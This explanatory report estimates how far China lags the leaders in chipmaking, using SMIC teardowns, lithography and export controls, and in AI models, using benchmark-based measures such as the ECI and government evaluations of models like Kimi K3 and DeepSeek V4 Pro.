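Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres. The number is a marketing convention, so two companies' 7nm processes can differ, and analysts have to measure the chips to compare them.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, describe how the research company SemiAnalysis tore down the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro phones. The team photographed the chip's surface, cut thin slices through it and examined them with an electron microscope. The two most important measurements are the distance between neighbouring transistor gates and the height of a standard cell, the small block from which designers assemble a chip. On SMIC's N+3 process, the distance was 57 nanometres and the height was 228 nanometres.

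The team used such measurements to calculate the chip's transistor density, taking an average weighted 60% to a simple logic gate and 40% to a larger storage circuit. The result was 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. A cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6 process had 107.7 million, so the two processes are close in density.

The last step is to find out when the leader first shipped something similar. The MediaTek chip came out in 2022, but TSMC had begun volume production on N6 in 2020. Counting from the MediaTek chip would make SMIC's lag two years too short.

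A single measurement can also mislead. N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into a given area than the densest version of Intel's process, even though the closest wires on N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart, compared with 36 on Intel's newest laptop processors. Intel moved the power wires to the back of its chip, so the wires on the front need not be so close together. The comparison of wire spacing still inspired headlines about China beating Intel.

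Teardowns are useful for disproving rumours. In 2025, Chinese reports said that Huawei's new folding laptop contained a 5nm chip from SMIC. LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* recounts how TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made with SMIC's older 7nm process. However, a teardown proves only that SMIC made some working chips, not how many it discarded or what the chips cost.

### SMIC's lag at each generation

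Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan National Science Council believes China is 10 years behind TSMC* dates TSMC's first 7nm process to 2018 and SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, N+2, to 2023. SemiAnalysis had reported chips from SMIC's first generation, N+1, about a year earlier. The table adds two older processes and compares the years in which each company began volume production. For SMIC's recent processes, it uses the year in which chips appeared.

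| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16nm (TSMC) and 14nm (SMIC) | 2015 | late 2019 | over 4 years |
| First 7nm (N7 and N+1) | 2018 | 2022 | 4 years |
| Second 7nm from SMIC (N7 and N+2) | 2018 | 2023 | 5 years |
| N6 and N+3 | 2020 | late 2025 | 5 years |
| 5nm | 2020 | not yet | over 6 years so far |

SMIC's lag has therefore stayed between four and five years for a decade. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3, the process in the last row, as a scaled-up version of SMIC's 7nm technology and reports that it is significantly less dense than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Huawei was one of the first customers for TSMC's 5nm process, until American export controls ended its access in late 2020. Five years later, its best phone used a less advanced process than TSMC's 5nm.

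TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* gives a longer lag, putting SMIC four years behind in 2023 and six years behind in 2026. Much of the difference comes from the date of measurement. N+3 was about five years behind when it appeared in late 2025, but a follower's lag grows by a month every month until its next process arrives. On TechInsights' figures, SMIC was at TSMC's level of about 2019 in 2023 and of about 2020 in 2026, so it took three years to make about one year of TSMC's progress.

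### Why estimates range from two years to more than ten

Some estimates compare chip design and others compare manufacturing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, put China two years behind in designing logic chips and five years behind in manufacturing them, according to Evertiq's *China is 5 years behind global chip leaders, says report*. Good design can partly compensate for an old manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier, although its process resembles one that TSMC introduced five years earlier.

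Huawei compares less well on power efficiency. Apple's current low-power core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Even the fast core of Apple's M1, released in 2020, was 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power.

Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro of autumn 2026, seems to narrow the gap again. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein put Huawei about three years behind Apple in phone chips, down from four with the previous generation. Yet the manufacturing process apparently has not changed. An analyst on social media who studied photographs of the chip concluded that it stacks one N+3 logic layer on an N+2 memory layer.

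Huawei says this stacking raised density by 55%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. The company claims this gain at the same process node, according to Li (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. The chip has two layers, so each averages 119 million transistors per square millimetre, fewer than the 155 million in the previous chip's single layer. Counted Huawei's way, an AMD processor due in 2026 would reach 460 million, well above the 295 million Huawei is aiming for in 2031.

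The stacked layer also does less than Huawei's name for the technique, LogicFolding, might suggest. A teardown found that it held mostly memory and input/output circuits, according to *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). Stacking still gives Huawei another way to bring its finished phones closer to Apple's, even if SMIC gets no closer to TSMC.

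Estimates of the lag also depend on whether analysts look at the first working chips or at profitable production. In mid-2025 an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen believed that SMIC was running a "5.5nm" process on a pilot line with yields below 20%. This was probably N+3, and phones with chips made on that process were on sale by the end of the year.

The estimate of more than ten years comes from Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science Council, who gave it to legislators in 2024. He was rejecting a Japanese report that put China only three years behind, based on a Huawei phone processor, and argued that SMIC could barely make 7nm chips while TSMC was moving to 2nm. Ten years is too long if the lag is measured by how long ago TSMC reached SMIC's level, because TSMC had introduced its 7nm process only six years before. The estimate is more plausible as a forecast of how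 long SMIC will need to reach 2nm.

Ahmad and Wagner's outlook for SMIC gives some idea of that forward-looking lag. They think SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5nm process, but would take longer than the roughly two years between N+2 and N+3. N+4 would then arrive around 2028, about eight years after TSMC's 5nm. A further process, N+5, might match one version of Intel's current technology at much higher cost. If that step also took more than two years, N+5 would arrive after 2030 and still trail TSMC's 2nm process, which was due to enter volume production in late 2025.

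### Printing fine lines with coarse light

A lithography machine uses light to project a chip's pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines, called immersion scanners, shine light through a film of water and can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in one pass. The finest wires on N+3 are less than half that distance apart.

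SMIC gets around this limit with multiple patterning. It prints a line, coats both sides with a thin film and removes the original, which leaves two lines in place of one. Repeating the process gives four lines. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC starts N+3's transistors with lines 128 nanometres apart, then halves the spacing to 64 and again to 32. The closest wires in TSMC's N6 are about 40 nanometres apart, which takes only one doubling.

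Every doubling adds deposition and etching steps, and extra masks to cut away lines the design does not need. Each new pattern must also line up with those already on the wafer. If every extra step ruined 1% of the chips, twenty extra steps would ruin about 18%. TrendForce reports that multiple patterning significantly lowers yields, slows production and raises costs.

TSMC made its first 7nm chips with DUV, so the lack of EUV cannot explain why SMIC's first 7nm chips came four years later. TSMC adopted EUV only later, in 2019 for an improved 7nm process and in 2020 for 5nm. SMIC had to learn to do with DUV what TSMC had already done. SemiAnalysis credits part of SMIC's progress to engineers who had worked at TSMC and moved to the mainland.

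Huawei's designers also cannot buy the leading American chip-design software. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin 9030's logic, while TSMC offers a dense type and a fast type on N6. They attribute this partly to China's less developed design tools and partly to SMIC's small number of customers.

### Yield, capacity and the price of a factory

Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yields, and their estimates differ widely. LaPedus quotes the TD Cowen analyst's figure of 60% to 70% for 7nm chips in 2025, up from less than 40% when production began in late 2023. The consultant Sam Wang calculated yields of 25% to 46% for 7nm-class versions of three Huawei chips, and 15% to 36% for 5nm-class versions. The three were a phone processor and two AI chips, which are larger.

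A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and half of all small chips have none, only a quarter of chips with twice the area will have none. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) therefore predicts that N+3 will be good enough for phones but will give low yields on large AI processors.

Moving from 7nm to 5nm means making 28% more chips per working chip at the upper end of Wang's estimates and 67% more at the lower end. These figures exclude the higher cost of processing each wafer.

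TD Cowen put SMIC's 7nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month in 2025, of which Huawei bought about 15,000. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) puts China's output of such chips in early 2026 at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. The government wants 100,000 within one to two years. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it has told SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, to spread production. Hua Hong can therefore follow SMIC with SMIC's cooperation, which SMIC never had from TSMC.

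A new leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion. TSMC announced in 2024 that its three Arizona factories would cost over $65 billion. Lithography machines account for much of the cost. Envisioning, a technology research site, puts the price of an EUV machine at $380 million, which is about right for the newest model, but older ones cost roughly half as much. In 2024 TSMC invested about $30 billion and SMIC about $7 billion, so SMIC would have had trouble matching TSMC's factories even with unrestricted access to equipment.

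### China's own lithography machines

ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report that a state-backed company in Shanghai has started mass-producing Chinese immersion scanners, with the first machines due at SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT in 2026. Only a month earlier, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* had estimated, from the history of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, that China would reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

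Whether that forecast has already failed depends on what counts as commercial scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year and ASML's at 130. Chinese factories already use an estimated 350 of ASML's immersion scanners, and replacing them at five a year would take 70 years. The machines also have to run reliably in a factory, and a shipping date doesn't show that they do.

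EUV is much further off. Only ASML has ever sold EUV machines, which took decades to develop and contain more than 100,000 components each. A team in Shenzhen that included former ASML employees finished a prototype in early 2025, but as of August 2026 it had not produced any chips.

In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex presented a light source for EUV machines and said that 90% of the light source's components were Chinese. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's first machines for volume production used about 250 watts. A weaker source needs longer exposures, so the machine processes fewer wafers an hour.

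Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Such scepticism has sometimes been wrong, as when the immersion scanners arrived sooner than forecasters expected, but an EUV machine is far harder to build.

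### The controls and the fight over servicing

The controls tightened in stages. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld permission for ASML to ship an EUV machine that SMIC had ordered. The United States restricted sales to SMIC in December 2020, and in October 2022 it introduced much broader controls on equipment for advanced chips. SMIC could still buy many DUV machines.

A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would close much of that gap by banning the sale of immersion scanners to China. On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas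 an earlier version of the bill banned such servicing outright.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden support the Dutch position. Both outlets are Chinese state media and have reason to emphasize the dispute, but they quote European politicians' public statements.

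Opponents also argue that the bill would shorten China's lag. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said it would speed up the development of Chinese machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML expects to make about a fifth of its 2026 sales in China, so it has an interest in making this argument. But the argument has some merit, because Chinese chip makers have little reason to buy an inferior local machine while they can get ASML's.

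In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in the field, argues that if ASML's service technicians left, a Chinese company could take over the 350 scanners, study them part by part and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs. The engineer considers the data more valuable than the hardware. The essay also cites Nikon as an example of how hard the market is to enter. Nikon's immersion scanners are said to be as good as ASML's, but they cannot get into advanced factories.

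The softened rule weakens this argument, because ASML might still get permission to service many machines. Supporters of the bill expect an immediate effect. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without foreign tools China would probably be unable to make its own chips for years. Both sides could be right if China makes fewer chips in the short run but builds better chipmaking machines later.

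### Denial and difficulty

SMIC's record before 2019 helps separate the effect of the controls from the difficulty of making advanced chips. SMIC was already four years behind at 28nm and slightly more at 14nm, which it had developed before the Dutch government blocked the EUV machine. That earlier lag also partly reflects older export rules, which had long slowed sales of the newest equipment to China. Still, most of the present five-year lag predates the controls in force today.

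Companies with full access to equipment have also fallen behind. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry owned by the wealthy government of Abu Dhabi, had bought EUV machines and was developing a 7nm process. It gave up in August 2018 because it decided too few customers would pay for such chips to justify the investment. UMC, which is based in Taiwan like TSMC, stopped at 14nm.

Intel led the industry until the mid-2010s. It planned to introduce its 10nm process in 2016, but reached volume production only in 2019. The process was roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7nm. Intel used DUV with several rounds of patterning, as SMIC does now, and its management blamed much of the delay on this method. Intel's next process used EUV and was also about two years late, reaching customers in December 2023.

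Any effect of denying SMIC EUV machines should be clearest in the step from 7nm to 5nm, where TSMC adopted them. TSMC took two years, from 2018 to 2020. SMIC sold its first 7nm chips in 2022 and more than four years later has not matched TSMC's 5nm process, so it has already taken at least two years longer. But Intel took just over four years for a similar step, from 2019 to 2023, even though it could get every machine it wanted, so SMIC might have been slow even with EUV.

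The evidence that denying SMIC EUV tools raises its costs is stronger than the evidence that it delays SMIC, because SMIC needs extra patterning steps to reach a density that TSMC reaches with fewer. Denial also limits how far SMIC can advance, since each further advance without EUV is harder than the last.

The export controls have helped SMIC in one respect, by giving it a large customer for its 7nm chips. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7nm for lack of customers. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers before 2020, but it can no longer use TSMC and now buys about three quarters of SMIC's 7nm wafers, at yields that a customer with a choice might not accept.

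## Benchmark measurements of how far AI followers are behind

Analysts can measure a chip's transistor density with an electron microscope, but they have to estimate an AI model's capability from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They calculate a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. For the strongest Chinese models of spring and summer 2026, the estimates range from under a month to more than eight months. Most of this spread comes from the choice of tests and dates, and the more careful measurements fall between four and eight months.

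### From test scores to a lag in months

A single benchmark works only over a limited range, because weak models fail nearly every task and strong ones solve nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index estimates one number for each model, its capability, and two for each benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. In the usual form of such a model:

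expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed scores. This allows comparisons between two models scored on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

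Suppose one model has a capability of 150 and another 160, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, they score 50% and 73%. On one with a difficulty of 130, they score 88% and 95%. The same ten-point lead produces a gap of 23 percentage points on the harder benchmark and seven on the easier one.

*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May. By October the gap was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because they don't convert into months, and a percentage gap can shrink without any catching up if both sides approach the top of the scale.

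A follower's lag on the ECI is the time between its release and that of the first leading model with at least the same score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average three months, or about seven ECI points, behind the most capable models. For early 2026, the average lag was four months and the gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Chinese models have been further behind. Epoch AI reports that they have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That average includes the early years, when Chinese developers were much weaker, and excludes American open-weight models. In May 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 still scored below the original GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old. Two months later the American company Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1, only a month after the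 first closed model at its level.

### Kimi K2.6, counted two ways

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, in April 2026. The first closed model to reach that score was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. GPT-5, from August 2025, falls just short at 150.0, as does GPT-5.1 at 149.7. If GPT-5 had scored 1.6 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error, the lag would be more than eight months.

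The alternative is to convert the gap in points into time. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the scores of record-setting models since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with six for earlier kinds of model. At 14 points a year, the average gap of eight points in early 2026 equals nearly seven months, compared with the four that Epoch AI counted between releases.

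The two methods disagree mainly because leaders advance in jumps. The trend line passes Kimi K2.6's score in mid-September 2025, seven months before that model's release. No model passed the score until two months after the trend line did, when Gemini 3 Pro beat it by almost two points. Counting from the first model that scored above the follower leaves out the time the leader spent getting there, so it tends to give a shorter lag than the trend line does.

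The leaders were also improving faster than usual. From December 2025 to April 2026, the highest score rose from 155.1 to 161.7, or about 18 points a year. At that rate, an eight-point gap represents just over five months of progress.

A model's measured lag can depend heavily on which earlier model it is compared with. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, scored between OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, and o1, then five weeks old. Its lag was therefore four months if measured from o1-mini, the last record it had beaten, and five weeks if measured from o1, the first model above it. Using a trend line avoids that choice but would hide a sudden change of pace.

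### Public tests and private tests

Some questions from a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can also train on similar tasks until the score rises. Either would make a follower look closer to the leader than it is in ordinary use. Private benchmarks, whose questions stay with the tester, offer some protection.

In spring 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Each lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model reaching the same score. The benchmarks yielded about 110 such lags.

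Training towards known tests is the obvious explanation for the difference, but there are others. All the benchmarks that mainly test reasoning were private, so the difference may reflect weaker reasoning in open-weight models. Testers who want to protect private questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower scores. Some of the private tests were not entirely private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and this could have raised closed models' scores and lengthened the apparent lag.

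The trend over time is even less certain. On those 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. But yaroslavvb, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months.

scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers it a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Chinese developers may have improved fastest at exactly those tasks. In that case both trends could be right, each for its own set of tests.

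### Official evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions were not public. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. The results in DeepSeek's own report suggested a lag of about two months.

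CAISI also uses item response theory, on a scale where every 400 additional points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The gap varied widely across benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on three sets of competition mathematics problems and was one percentage point behind on graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. On the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek scored 46% and Opus scored 63%.

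These results fit the suspicion that developers train towards public tests, but they don't prove it. Both models scored above 90% on the mathematics, which leaves little room for a difference, while PortBench is hard enough to separate them. A cleaner experiment would compare public and private tests of the same skill and difficulty.

A similar pattern appeared with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two Anthropic models that were three weeks and two months old, but on PortBench it scored well below Opus 4.6.

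The table lists these measurements alongside the lags on two indexes. The ECI column shows how much earlier the first closed model with at least the same score came out, based on Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Months behind at release | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis index | ECI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (24 April 2026) | about 2 | 2.2 | 8.5 | about 8 |
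| GLM-5.2 (16 June 2026) | 0.6 to 2, coding only | 3.4 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | no lag given | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 | no lag given |

CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the American lead. However, it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, ran the Chinese models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend, and reproduced some of their published results. Its lag estimates are within a month of those based on the ECI, which a private organisation calculates from a different mix of tests. The two sets of estimates agree closely enough that a lag of two or three months in general capability is unlikely for either DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2.

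*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025, so followers seem to have gained ground, at least on the institute's narrow cyber tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute as finding a larger gap elsewhere.

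### Kimi K3 and later measurements

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is programming what users see on a web page. Until then, American officials and executives had relied on estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

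Moonshot's own results supported the same conclusion. Kimi K3 outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of 35 benchmarks and outperformed Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and 24 of them test vision or agent tasks. None covers cybersecurity, biology or the use of very long texts. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

scaling01 measured a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI range runs from the first American model above Kimi K3 to the last record below it. It rested on a preliminary score of 155.5, and Epoch AI's later score is 157.3. The higher score still lies between the same two models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range stands.

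Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. At the lower end, the first American model to match it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, a lag of seven months. At the upper end, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, a lag of just under three months. Kimi K3 was therefore months behind in general capability, even if it was level with the leaders in front-end coding.

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, each model had to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The assessment is preliminary and does not convert these gaps into months.

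Later estimates have not settled the question. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its four-month figure from Mozilla, which promotes open-source software. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but a nine-month lag would undo most of what Kimi K3 had gained.

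### Models that exist before their release

All these lags are measured by release dates, although a developer may have finished a model long before releasing it. The clearest known case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it starting on 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce the model until 7 April, and its first generally available model of similar strength, Fable 5, followed on 9 June.

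scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. The first public model above that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. When a follower reaches 161, a count from GPT-5.5 Pro will therefore give a lag about two months shorter than a count from the day Anthropic's staff could first use Mythos Preview. It is not certain, however, that the February version was as good as the one Anthropic later announced.

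Unreleased models have little effect on the estimate of Kimi K3's lag, because the publicly available GPT-5.4 Pro passed K3's level on 5 March, nine days after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic. They distort estimates of the leader's current lead more, because the leader's best internal model may be well above the best one on sale.

Followers also finish their models before releasing them. If both sides waited equally long, the lag between releases would equal the lag between completion dates. scaling01 thinks that American developers wait longer because they do more thorough safety testing, which could make the true lag about a month longer than the lag between releases. Outsiders cannot check this because companies rarely publish the date a model was ready.

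### How long a leader's level stays unmatched

Most of the lags so far are measured backwards from the follower's release. Lags can also be measured forwards, from a past leader's release until a follower matched it. Epoch AI's data contain 13 reasoning models, all American, that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. By 1 September 2026, Chinese models had matched ten of them, after 3.8 to 9.4 months and 6.5 months on average.

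Z.ai's GLM-5.1 caught up with GPT-5 in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. Followers took 9.4 months to catch up with OpenAI's o3, counting from its release, or 13 months from its first presentation in December 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max caught up with Gemini 3 Pro after six months.

The 6.5-month average leaves out the three records that were still unmatched in September. Unfinished waits like these also affect the Tufts figures for drugs. GPT-5.4 Pro's record had stood for almost six months by then, and those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 were more recent. The average will rise if followers take longer than 6.5 months to match these three.

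The forward-looking lag for the newest models can only be forecast. scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and projected that they would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a lag of about nine months. These forecast lags are roughly twice the backward-looking lag of Kimi K3, partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of the American trend.

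The forecast also used Kimi K3's preliminary score, which was later raised by less than two points to 157.3. From there, Moonshot would need 3.7 more points to reach 161, which would take a little over three months at its estimated rate of 13.8 points a year. A Chinese model would then reach 161 in October 2026, six and a half months after Mythos Preview and two months earlier than forecast.

The choice of index matters even more for long forecasts. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never catching up on the ECI. Both forecasts assume that recent rates of progress continue, so they can't account for changes such as new limits on [distillation], the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs.

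### Followers inside the United States

Some American developers are as far behind the leaders as the Chinese ones, although they face no export limits on chips. The table applies the same rule to each company's highest-scoring model from July or August 2026 in Epoch AI's data.

| Company | Model and release date | ECI | First model at that level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 5.3 |
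| xAI | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.0 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small, 15 July | 150.2 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 9.2 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 4.9 |
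| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 6.2 |

The differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Meta's and DeepSeek's models each scored about a tenth of a point higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. If either had scored slightly lower, its lag would be about eight months.

Google's position also depends on its release schedule. Its Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025, but the model in the table is from its smaller, cheaper Flash line. Releasing a larger model could have removed most of Google's lag in a day.

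Only OpenAI and Anthropic were close together at the top. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 3.6 months behind OpenAI in November 2025, and its Opus 4.7 was 2.3 months behind in April 2026. In June, Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro after less than seven weeks. Its 0.8-point margin is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

A lag of about half a year is common among well-funded American companies that can buy the best chips. Export controls may still slow Chinese developers, who might otherwise be closer to the frontier than Google, xAI and Meta, but a lag of this length does not by itself show that the controls are working.

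## What AI followers copy and what they must build

A company trying to match a leading AI developer can read published papers, start from an open-weight model, hire the leader's staff and train on its models' answers, but it still needs its own computing power and has to run its own training. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains, borrowing narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If the same paper makes both twice as efficient, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power is still at a tenfold disadvantage.

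### Published methods, data and open weights

Chinese developers describe many of their training methods in technical reports. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists several, including GRPO, DeepSeek's less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and MuonClip, which Moonshot used to keep a very long training run stable. According to the comment, Muon, the method behind MuonClip, roughly doubles training efficiency. Followers developed both GRPO and MuonClip, and the leaders can read the same reports.

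Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much public datasets and training recipes improved between 2019 and 2025 by training small models with those from each year. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer using only public material in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power it would have needed in 2019 for the same result. But the largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 1/400,000 of what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. The experiment also covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

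Some methods help large developers more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. With 10^15 operations, switching to the Transformer from the older design it replaced helped as much as having six times the computing power. With 10^17 operations, it helped as much as having 28 times the computing power. At that rate, a company with ten times its rival's computing power gets about 2.2 times as much benefit from the switch, so if both companies adopt the Transformer, the effective gap between them grows from tenfold to more than twentyfold. Other methods may behave differently.

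A follower can skip pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight model. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Open weights are only a starting point for a company trying to reach the frontier, since the best open models were about four months behind it in early 2026.

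### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one. Suppose the teacher gives one word 60%, another 30% and a third 10%. In the original form of distillation, the student learns all three probabilities. A company that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the chosen word, so its student has to learn from a large number of finished answers.

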